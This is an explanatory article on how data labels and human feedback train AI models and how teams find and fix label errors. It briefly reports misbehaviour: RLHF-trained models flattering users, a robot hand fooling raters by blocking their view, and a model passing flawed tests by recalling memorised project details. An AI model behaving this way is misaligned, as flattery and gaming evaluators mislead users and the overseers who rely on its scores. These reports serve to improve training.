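# Improving data labelling and human feedback to fix failures in AI models

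## What labels and human feedback do in training

Data labelling means attaching answers to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be the word "horse" on a photograph, the transcript of a recording or a pathologist's verdict on a slide. Human feedback is a broader term for people's judgements of a model's output, for instance that one answer is better than another. AI developers use both labels and feedback to train and test models. The people who supply them, known as annotators, range from online pieceworkers to practising lawyers and physicians. When a model makes errors, flatters its users or ignores instructions, people often propose improving the labels and feedback and training it again. How much this can help depends on how training uses them.

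### From labelled examples to a chat model

A model that sorts photographs of animals is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each category, say 0.3 for horse and 0.7 for cow. If the label is "horse", the training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled answer. Here the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the model had given "horse" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be only about 0.1. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Over many photographs, these small shifts produce a model that can also sort pictures from outside the training set. Training sets can be large. ImageNet, a standard one for image recognition, grew from 3.2 million images that more than 49,000 online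 workers had labelled.

This procedure adjusts the parameters to match the label, whether or not the label is correct. If an annotator labels a picture of a horse "cow", it pushes the parameters towards "cow". A wrong label in the test set instead makes a correct answer count as a mistake.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained without annotators. In this stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, and the text itself supplies the right answer. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows the company's 2020 model GPT-3 responding to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three more similar requests.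 This is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, on the difference between predicting the next word and doing what a user wants.

Developers close the gap in stages. For the moon-landing prompt, an annotator first writes a good answer, perhaps four short sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the moon. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, applies the next-token penalty to this answer, so each word serves as the label for its position. Developers usually leave the prompt's words out of the penalty, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model therefore learns to produce answers rather than requests.

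The fine-tuned model can write several answers to the same prompt. If one is accurate but uses terms like "lunar orbit insertion", and another uses only words that a six-year-old knows, an annotator picks the plainer one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for the kind of answer that annotators chose. A large part of the appeal of comparisons is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

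In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators don't have to read these answers. Their preferences affect the language model only through the scores, so it can also learn preferences they never meant to express, such as one for longer answers.

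Fine-tuning trains the model to produce one particular text, token by token, while RLHF, as Lambert points out, works on whole answers and also shows the model which kinds of answer to avoid. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the full sequence of stages to build InstructGPT. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final stage, which needed no additional human labels.

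Training recipes have grown much larger since. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, first used about a million examples of instructions and answers, most of which came from other models. Its training then used about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By 2026, the developers of several open models were training separate specialists for different domains and then distilling them into a single model. Paid human work now focuses more on writing prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do. According to Lambert, there is no public information on how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

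### Forms of human input

Written answers and comparisons are two of the forms that a human judgement can take. Each form carries some information and drops the rest.

| Form | What the annotator supplies | What a model can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | One answer from a fixed list | Which class the example belongs to | Anything for which the list has no option |
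| Written answer | A full response to a prompt | One good way to respond, word by word | Which other responses are as good, and which are bad |
| Comparison | A choice of the better of two answers | What people prefer, relative to the alternative | How much better it is, and whether either answer is correct |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | Whether a user liked it | The reason, and what would have been better |
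| Step mark | A verdict on each step of a solution | Where the reasoning goes wrong | Often, how to put the step right |
| Rubric | A list of separate criteria for marking an answer | Which requirements the answer met | Any quality that nobody wrote down |

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between how much a form of feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it. Comparisons are efficient but lose information, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose annotators always give answers of type A a value of 1. They give answers of type B a value of 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook what is good about them and give 0. In head-to-head comparisons A wins 60% of the time, so training favours A, even though the average value of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four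 times that of A.

Numerical ratings would have captured the difference, but annotators find it harder to score an answer than to choose between two, they use the scale differently from one another, and the order in which they see the answers affects the scores. Some developers compromise by asking annotators how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of up to eight points. Lambert notes that developers have often then discarded this extra information and trained the reward model only on which answer won. The winning answer may also be plainly wrong, if the other was worse.

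A rubric separates qualities that a comparison combines into a single judgement. One of Lambert's example rubrics has ten criteria for answering a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as using engaging language. An engaging answer with four artefacts might well win a comparison, but it would still break the rule that requires five.

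### Five causes of failure

Training teaches a model to reproduce the judgements in its labels and feedback, so better judgements should produce a better model. This works when faulty judgements caused the failure, but judgements can be faulty in several ways, and a fix for one kind of fault does not help with another.

Sometimes the labels are wrong. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed people who build AI for fields such as health, farming and finance. One of them, who worked on credit assessment in India, estimated that 10 to 15% of an insurer's past claims decisions, which served as the labels, were inaccurate. The remedy is to find the wrong labels and correct or remove them, but that was hardly possible here because nobody could settle the old claims again, and two reviewers might disagree about a claim anyway.

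That kind of disagreement is often a sign of vague instructions. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gives a small example in which one transcriber writes "um, yes please" and another writes "um … yes please" for the same recording. Neither is careless, but the model receives inconsistent labels, and a second round of labelling under the same instructions would produce the same split. It helps to add a rule to the annotation guidelines and then relabel the examples it affects.

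A dataset can lack important cases even if every label in it is correct. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who received its predictions disputed them. The data left out most of the poaching attacks, which checking the existing labels would not have revealed. The team needed new examples and the patrollers' knowledge of which ones were missing.

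A harder case arises when raters reward the wrong quality. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object by watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because on a screen this looked like grasping. With language models, a confident tone is often what misleads raters, and it can win approval for wrong answers. Length, formatting and agreement with the user can also sway them, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because its answers were too flattering. Adding raters of the same kind does not help, since they see the same things and make the same mistake. A fix has to change what raters can see or check, what the guidelines ask them to reward, or who does the rating.

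Correcting labels cannot fix the remaining failures, because their causes lie elsewhere. A language model without a search tool cannot reliably identify the current president, because its training data stops at some date. It also cannot sort the papers in a user's downloads folder unless somebody connects it to the folder. Annotators can help teach a model when to use a tool, but the tool has to exist. In the interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, developers of a system for detecting traffic violations reported that it failed after the weather had moved a camera slightly. Casper and colleagues stress that a model can also behave badly in use even if every reward during training was correct, because it may have learned a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one. More varied examples can make this less likely, but correcting labels doesn't help because they were already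 right.

Some failures fit more than one category. One eye-disease model, trained on clean images, failed when small specks of dust appeared on the pictures. This is a missing case if the developers respond by adding dusty images to the training data, as some interviewees did deliberately to make their models more robust. If they clean the lens instead, it is a hardware fault. Either fix would work, and the choice depends largely on cost.

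### The argument for putting data first

Many developers start with the model's design or training settings rather than its data. The data-centric AI movement is a reaction to that habit. Ai Xin's *Artificial Intelligence and Data* traces the movement to a campaign that Ng began in March 2021. Ng argued that researchers had for decades competed on benchmarks by holding the data fixed and improving the code, but that many practical projects would advance faster if they held the code fixed and improved the data. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the approach as systematically designing datasets and engineering their quality and quantity, and presents it as a complement to work on models. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (2022) describes the older practice as preparing the data once, at the start, and then leaving it alone.

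Ng's claim applies mainly to datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples, where a few dozen inconsistent labels are a noticeable share of the data. The letter making this claim is based on experience and includes no experiment. It would be a mistake to assume, without checking, that the claim also holds for a language model with a million fine-tuning examples.

The best-known evidence that teams neglect data comes from Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research, who interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. They studied what they call data cascades, in which a problem with data causes further damage downstream, often unnoticed for a long time. Some took two to three years to appear. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more. Teams neglected data mostly because work on models brings publications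 and jobs, while nobody tracks careful data work. One community health worker in India, for example, had stopped taking care over data collection because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way.

These percentages come from 53 people's recollections of their own projects, and some of those people were recruited through personal contacts. They do not measure how often AI projects in general fail because of data, or how much the models would have improved with better data. Much of the trouble also came from sources other than labels. The most common trigger, which affected 55% of the practitioners, was the messiness of the physical world, such as shifting cameras, unserviced equipment and changes in the landscape. Too little expertise in the field where the AI was used came next at 43%, followed by conflicting incentives at 32% and poor documentation at 21%. The study is good evidence that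 data work gets too little care, but weaker evidence for any particular way of spending money on it.

Firms that sell labelling services and software have eagerly taken up this argument. Ng founded and runs Landing AI, whose software helps manufacturers label images, and Fortune (2021) reported the company's $57 million funding round in the same article as his case for data-centric AI. Scale AI, a large labelling company, published *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021), a post that quotes Ng and summarises the Google interviews. The post reports that the physical world was the most common source of trouble, but the products it presents are for annotation, data collection, data management and simulated scenes. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and people who label data for a living know a lot about how labelling goes wrong, but a seller of labels gains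 little by telling customers that their labels were fine.

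## Finding out whether a failure comes from the labels

When a model's answer disagrees with the label on a test example, either may be wrong. A team that guesses which one is at fault may collect data to fix mistakes the model never made, or pay for label corrections that change nothing. To find out, the team draws a random sample of the failures, asks people to judge the examples again without seeing the old labels, and sorts the results by cause. It then checks a random sample of the whole dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong. The team should check the test set before the training set, because a faulty test set gives misleading results for every later fix.

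### Judging failures afresh

OpenAI did something close to this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Software tests serve as the labels here, since a model's code counts as correct only if it passes all of them. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, it had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six experienced engineers checked each of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

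They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails unless the programmer happens to use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't require, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The way to fix these failures was to loosen the tests or write fuller descriptions, rather than train the model more.

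Reviewers should not see the old label or the model's answer, because either may sway them in doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar precaution in an audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as suspect. Five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own judgement before they read the software's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

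The pattern of the new judgements points to a cause.

| Result of the fresh judgements | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree on an answer other than the label | Wrong label | Correct it |
| Reviewers disagree with one another | Vague guidelines, or an ambiguous example | Add a rule, or accept several answers |
| Reviewers confirm the label, and the training set has few similar examples | Missing cases | Collect more examples |
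| Reviewers confirm the label, but experts or measurements contradict it | Systematic error | Change what reviewers can check, or who reviews |
| Reviewers confirm the label with information that the model never receives | A cause outside the labels | Give the model the information |

Labels can be wrong in several ways. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard dataset of 400,000 scanned pages, each labelled with one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the audit found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. For 3.8% of the pages, a different category was correct, so a new label would fix them. Another 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Fixing those pages means changing the list of categories, allowing several labels per page, or removing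 the pages.

Sometimes the annotators could not have known the right answer. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, examined datasets whose annotators had to infer a person's opinion from a single tweet. Three of the researchers judged the tweets again with other posts by the same person, and disagreed with 31.7% of 491 labels for the writer's stance on topics such as abortion. They blame the guidelines rather than careless annotators. Some labels may differ, though, because the researchers were judging the writer, whereas the original annotators were judging the tweet. The study's highest figure, 48.7% for hate speech, comes from 76 posts on which the original annotators had already disagreed, so it doesn't represent the whole dataset.

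The new reviewers make mistakes too. A team can measure how many by mixing in examples from a gold set, for which it already knows the correct labels. Guo (2026) did this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, which audits ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that an image classifier had got wrong. One annotator labelled pictures without seeing model outputs and found that 41% of those from outside ImageNet had wrong labels. But on pictures with known answers, the annotator had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. If the annotator missed the same share in the audit, the true rate would be about 41% × 14/10, or 57%. This correction is very uncertain because there were so few known answers, and its 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%.

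### Estimating the error rate

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen examples and find 24 wrong labels. The estimated error rate p is 24/400, or 6%. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.06 × 0.94/400), about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 4% to 8%. The size of the dataset hardly affects the interval if the dataset is much larger than the sample. To halve the interval's width, reviewers would have to check 1,600 examples, four times as many.

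This interval accounts only for sampling error. An earlier study by Larson and others had estimated from 16,000 training pages that 8.1% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong, with a sampling error of about 0.4 points. On the same measure, the full review found 9.0% in the training set. Larson and Leach suspect that reviewers notice more borderline pages when they go through a whole category, and that some patterns only show up across many documents. The choice of reviewers can change the estimate more. Guo reports that one relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives an error rate of 11.1% and another gives 15.7%.

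A dataset's label error rate cannot be estimated from a sample of failures or from the labels that an error detector (software that picks out suspicious labels) flags, because both contain a far higher share of wrong labels than the full dataset. In Guo's data, 11.1% of all labels are wrong, but the share is 28% among images that one standard classifier gets wrong and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers get wrong.

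Let π be the error rate of the whole dataset, f the share of examples that the method selects, and c the share of all wrong labels that are in the selection. The error rate within the selection is then θ = πc/f. For the images that all 66 classifiers misclassify, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%. Given the dataset's overall error rate, c is about 21%, so about four fifths of the wrong labels are outside the selection. A team that reviews only the selected images learns θ and f, but it also needs c to work out π, and it can't know c without looking at the rest of the dataset.

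The same goes for the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified, which is 82 of the 138 problems that o3 often failed. Those 82 are 16% of all 500 problems, and this is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362.

A detector can still save work if reviewers also sample what it did not flag. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 examples. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged examples and find 100 wrong labels (50%), then check 200 of the others and find 4 (2%). Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives an estimated overall error rate of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. The 95% interval is about 1.9 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for a plain random sample of 400. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a method that predicts which labels an expert would correct, uses those predictions to direct the expert's review, and gives an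 interval that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. It typically needed substantially fewer checks to reach a given precision than other methods offering the same guarantee.

### How confident learning works

The best-known error detector is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). It compares each label with the prediction of a model that never trained on that example. To get such predictions, a program splits the dataset into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and applies it to the fifth, then repeats this until it has covered every part. For eight pictures, the result might look like this:

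| Picture | Label | Probability of horse | Probability of cow | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | horse | 0.95 | 0.05 | horse |
| B | horse | 0.85 | 0.15 | horse |
| C | horse | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| D | horse | 0.10 | 0.90 | cow |
| E | cow | 0.10 | 0.90 | cow |
| F | cow | 0.20 | 0.80 | cow |
| G | cow | 0.26 | 0.74 | cow |
| H | cow | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |

The last column depends on a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the model gives the class on pictures with that label. For horses this is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.10)/4 = 0.625, and for cows it is 0.71. A picture's confident class is the class whose probability exceeds its threshold, or the most probable such class if there are several. Picture D is a suspect because its label is "horse" but its confident class is cow. The most probable class for picture H, horse, also differs from its label,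 but H is not a suspect because its probability of 0.60 is below the horse threshold.

The method then estimates how many labels are wrong. Three of the four pictures labelled "horse" have a confident class, and for one of them it is "cow". If the same proportion holds for all four, about 1.3 of the "horse" labels are wrong. None of the "cow" labels seem to be wrong, so the estimated error rate is 1.3/8, or about 17%. In one common version, the program then picks roughly as many pictures from the class as it estimates are mislabelled, starting with those whose labels the model finds least probable. Here it would again pick D. The estimated rate depends entirely on the model's predictions, so it can't replace a random sample.

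Northcutt and colleagues used this method to find many existing errors in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and a standard set of handwritten digits. In their tests it beat other recent methods, but a later comparison was less favourable. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested 25 detectors in 17 settings. They had each detector flag as many labels as were actually wrong, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed.

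The most reliable detector in their tests averages the probabilities that the model gives each example over a single training run. It then ranks the examples by how far the average for the most likely other class exceeds the average for the labelled class. This works because a model tends to learn the general pattern early and memorise wrong labels only later. The table compares this detector with the version of confident learning described above.

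| Dataset | Labels that are wrong | Missed by the averaging detector | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors spread over all classes | 20% (artificial) | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | 20% (artificial) | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined human labels | 9% (real) | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 40% (real) | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M | 38% (real) | 28% | 38% |
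| Food-101N | 19% (real) | 35% | 45% |

On all six, flagging every example where the prediction differed from the label did about as well as confident learning or better. Pickler and colleagues developed the averaging detector themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but it also did better when it flagged the same number of suspects as confident learning. Detectors do worse on real mistakes than on most artificial ones. In three of the four datasets with real errors, even the best methods left about a quarter to a third of the errors in place after reviewers had checked as many examples as there were errors.

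### Hard examples that look like wrong ones

A label-error detector flags examples where the model's output conflicts with the label. Some of these examples are correctly labelled but unusual, and they can be the most useful ones for training the model.

Correctly labelled examples are most likely to be flagged as errors when they belong to rare classes, as Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. They used simple keyword rules to label a set of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate and the rest spam. The five messages with the lowest trust scores from their detector were all labelled "spam". Three of them really were spam, so deleting the flagged messages would have removed good examples of what the filter was supposed to catch. The model was underconfident about spam in general because spam is rare.

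The proposed remedy is calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. After calibration, the five least trusted messages included two phone advertisements that the rules had mislabelled as legitimate. Across 19 datasets, models trained on the filtered data did significantly better with calibration than without. A few dozen examples were enough for calibration to help, and the benefit levelled off once there were hundreds.

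Even with calibration, people still need to check the suspect examples. Among the ImageNet pictures that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single object. People who build "hard" benchmarks by keeping whatever current models get wrong want pictures of this last kind, but they mostly collect mislabelled ones.

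Systematic errors cause the opposite problem, because the detector doesn't flag them. Of the RVL-CDIP pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such pages as letters with high confidence. Larson and Leach found that confident learning therefore gave high scores to the wrong labels.

### When the test contains the same errors

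If the test set has the same systematic errors as the training set, a model scores higher for repeating them. RVL-CDIP contains copies of a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The page belongs to none of the 16 categories, but most copies have the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set. This prediction counted as correct for the 43 copies with that label.

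The best published model agrees with 98.8% of RVL-CDIP's test labels, but about 3.8% of the test pages are labelled with the wrong category when another category is right. Even if the 1.2% of pages where the model disagrees with the label were all among these, it would still have given the wrong label on more than two thirds of the mislabelled pages. Memorising may have helped it match those labels, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A model that had learned the difference between a letter and a memo would score lower on this test, so a team that corrected only its training labels could easily conclude that the correction had made its model worse.

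The 10.5% figure depends partly on rules that Larson and Leach wrote themselves, because the dataset's creators never defined the categories. They assigned scanned cheques to "budget" because cheques were more common there than under "invoice". That decision alone may account for a good part of the invoices they relabelled as budgets. The reviewers could also see each page's old label. When Larson and Leach fixed all of the dataset's defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. They also changed the duplicates and other things, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

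Guo's study of ImageNet-Hard shows why it matters to check the passes as well as the failures. Of the 5,464 images from ImageNet whose labels Guo could check, 32% had no correct label. Guo then scored the models again in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the old label as well as any object that the relabelling found in the picture, and it raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the objects that are in the picture, and leaves out pictures that contain none of ImageNet's categories. On the remaining pictures, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. Strict scoring turned 26% of the model's errors into successes, but it also turned 13% of its successes into errors, because the model had named an object that wasn't in the picture. Lenient scoring corrects for only the label errors that lowered the model's score,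 and so does rechecking only the failures.

As models improve, faults in the answer key cause a larger share of the remaining failures. If a test of 100 questions has 4 wrong answers in its key, a model that can solve 60% of the questions will be marked wrong on about 42, two or three of them only because of the key. A model that can solve 99% will be marked wrong on about five, four of them only because of the key.

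*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was initially scored as solving nearly 90% of them. Several of the answers marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem across six physics benchmarks. Experts audited answers that had been marked wrong, and in 63% of those cases the benchmark was at fault.

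Passes on such tests can be just as misleading. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that were almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when that parameter was added. The model's training data had evidently included material about the project, and the faulty test rewarded the model for recalling it.

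## Correcting labels that already exist

Once a team has found suspect labels, it can correct them, drop the examples, or give them less weight in training. It can also leave the labels unchanged and use a training method that tolerates errors. Picture D from the confident-learning example shows how these choices differ. It is labelled "horse", but the model gives horse a probability of 0.1 and cow 0.9.

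| Choice | Training target | Penalty for picture D |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the label | Horse | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |
| Relabel | Cow | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Drop the picture | None | 0 |
| Give it a quarter of the weight | Horse | 2.30/4 = 0.58 |
| Soften the label | Half horse, half cow | (2.30 + 0.11)/2 = 1.20 |
| Use a noise-tolerant method | Horse, assuming that annotators label 20% of cows "horse" | −ln(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1.27 |

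In the last row, the training program converts the model's prediction about the animal into a prediction about the label. The label would be "horse" if the animal is a horse (probability 0.1) or if it is one of the 20% of cows that annotators mislabel as horses (probability 0.2 × 0.9). A "horse" label on a cow is then less surprising, so it pushes the parameters less in the wrong direction. The method needs an estimate of how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.

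Relabelling keeps the example and removes the error, but somebody has to know the right label. A team can drop an example knowing only that its label is wrong, but if the error detector was mistaken, the team loses a good example, often a rare one. Giving suspect examples less weight or softening their labels limits the damage whether or not the detector was right.

Programs can also replace labels without human review, but they sometimes add more errors than they remove. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such programs on text and images, most of which had been labelled automatically. One program, which relabels examples to match their nearest neighbours, raised the share of wrong labels in a set of Yahoo questions from 40% to 48%. Another raised it from 19% to 30% in a set of news articles.

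The researchers' own program, Canola, trains a noise-tolerant model, waits until training has settled, moves each label part of the way towards the model's prediction, and repeats. It lowered the share of wrong labels in all 18 of their settings. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, that share fell from 38% to 28.5%. In the noisiest settings, models trained on Canola's corrected labels scored 8 to 67% higher than noise-tolerant methods trained on the original labels.

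### When cleaner labels beat more labels

A labelling budget can pay for checking old labels or for labelling new examples. A simple rule helps with this choice when there are two classes and every label has the same chance e of being flipped.

Suppose a share η of a group of similar-looking pictures show horses, and each label is flipped with probability e. The share labelled "horse" is then η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e. Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2e)(η − ½), so the flips multiply the majority's lead over one half by 1 − 2e. When η is close to one half, the random scatter of the labels stays about the same. The scatter of an average of n labels falls in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting the smaller lead equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This makes n noisy labels worth about (1 − 2e)²n clean ones.

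With 20% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.6² = 0.36, so 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600 clean ones. With 10% wrong, the factor is 0.8² = 0.64, so the same number of labels is worth about 6,400 clean ones. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as collecting 78% more labels.

In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) proved how much random label flips harm nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new example by a vote among the most similar training examples. Their result concerns the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest rate that any classifier could reach. For large datasets with d features (at least five), flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the excess error by (1 − 2e)^(−8/(d + 4)). Cutting the number of clean labels from n to (1 − 2e)²n has the same effect, because the excess error falls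 as n^(−4/(d + 4)). With 12 features and 20% of labels flipped, the excess error rises by only 29%, even though the flips do as much harm as removing almost two thirds of the clean labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)² in a more general bound on how many labels are enough.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labels, 20% of them wrong, and can pay for 10,000 more judgements. If it labels new examples at the same quality, it will have the equivalent of 20,000 × 0.36 = 7,200 clean labels. If it has flawless experts recheck the old ones, it will have 10,000. With only 10% wrong at the start, labelling new examples is better, giving the equivalent of 12,800 clean labels instead of 10,000. The two options are equal at an error rate of just under 15%.

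This comparison assumes that the experts make no mistakes and charge no more than the original annotators. Suppose instead that three annotators, each wrong 20% of the time, vote on every example. The majority is still wrong 10.4% of the time, so 10,000 examples with three labels each are worth about 6,300 clean labels. Labelling 30,000 different examples once each would be worth 10,800. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning* also finds that voting on every example needs slightly more labels in total than using each label on a different example. Voting makes more sense when new examples are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease.

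An error detector can make correction worthwhile even when few labels are wrong. In the example from the previous section, a detector flagged 1,000 of 10,000 labels. Half of the flagged labels were wrong, as were 2% of the rest. Correcting the flagged labels would cut the error rate from 6.8% to 1.8%. By the rule, this would add the equivalent of about 1,800 clean labels, while 1,000 new labels with the original error rate would add about 750.

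The rule assumes that errors are independent, equally likely for every example, and less common than correct labels, and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Even under these conditions, it does not hold for every method. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which 90% of examples belonged to one class and flipped 30% of the labels. Nearest-neighbour classifiers approached the best possible error rate of 7% as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, learned the wrong boundary, and more data did not help. Errors can improve a model if annotators tend to give borderline examples the label that is usually right for such cases.

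### Why plausible errors do more harm than random ones

With more than two classes, a model can tolerate many random errors. Suppose there are ten classes and only 20% of labels are right. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, each wrong class gets about 9%, so the right class is still the most common label. *Limited Gradient Descent* (2018) puts the limit on the error rate at (k − 1)/k for k classes, or 90% for ten.

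*Who Said What* (2017) tested this kind of noise on handwritten digits. Based on how much information each label carries, it predicted that 60,000 labels, of which 20% were correct, would be as useful as about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, they were as useful as about 1,000. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) also found that networks could learn digits from data with 50 random labels for every correct one. At that ratio, they needed 10,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for every correct one.

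People's mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. For instance, most of the RVL-CDIP pages that reviewers moved out of "letter" were memos. When all the errors go to a single rival class, the limit is 50%, however many classes there are, because beyond that the wrong label is more common than the right one. The theory chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt can ruin a classifier by changing a fairly small number of them.

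*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested how wrong labels on examples in a prompt affect the accuracy of Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options. When 30% of the available examples had wrong labels that were easy to confuse with the right ones, accuracy fell by 7.0 points. It fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were drawn evenly from all the options. In another test, accuracy fell by 13.2 points more when the wrong examples all had the same rival label than when the errors were spread over several labels. Deleting the examples reduced accuracy by 13.1 points less than giving them plausible wrong labels. The examples were only placed in the prompt and not used for training, so the figures may not carry over to training.

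### Asking again about doubtful items

Asking again only about doubtful items is cheaper than rechecking everything. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, tried this with active learning, in which people label the examples a model is least sure about. Labelling mistakes do more harm in active learning because these examples strongly affect where the model places the boundary between classes. Forhad and Shi set aside 20% of a fixed labelling budget for asking the same annotator again. Their program chose items that were close to the boundary or had different labels from similar items, and asked again about any one item at most three times.

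The annotator was a simulation that gave a random wrong answer 30% of the time. In the later rounds, accuracy on handwritten digits reached 95% with targeted re-asking, compared with 88% with random re-asking. On a harder set of small colour photographs, the figures were 47% and 43%. When the simulated annotator instead confused look-alike digits, such as 1 and 7, the final accuracy was 85% with targeted re-asking, 74% with random re-asking, and 70% when the whole budget went on new examples. When the error rate was only 10%, the choice of items made little difference.

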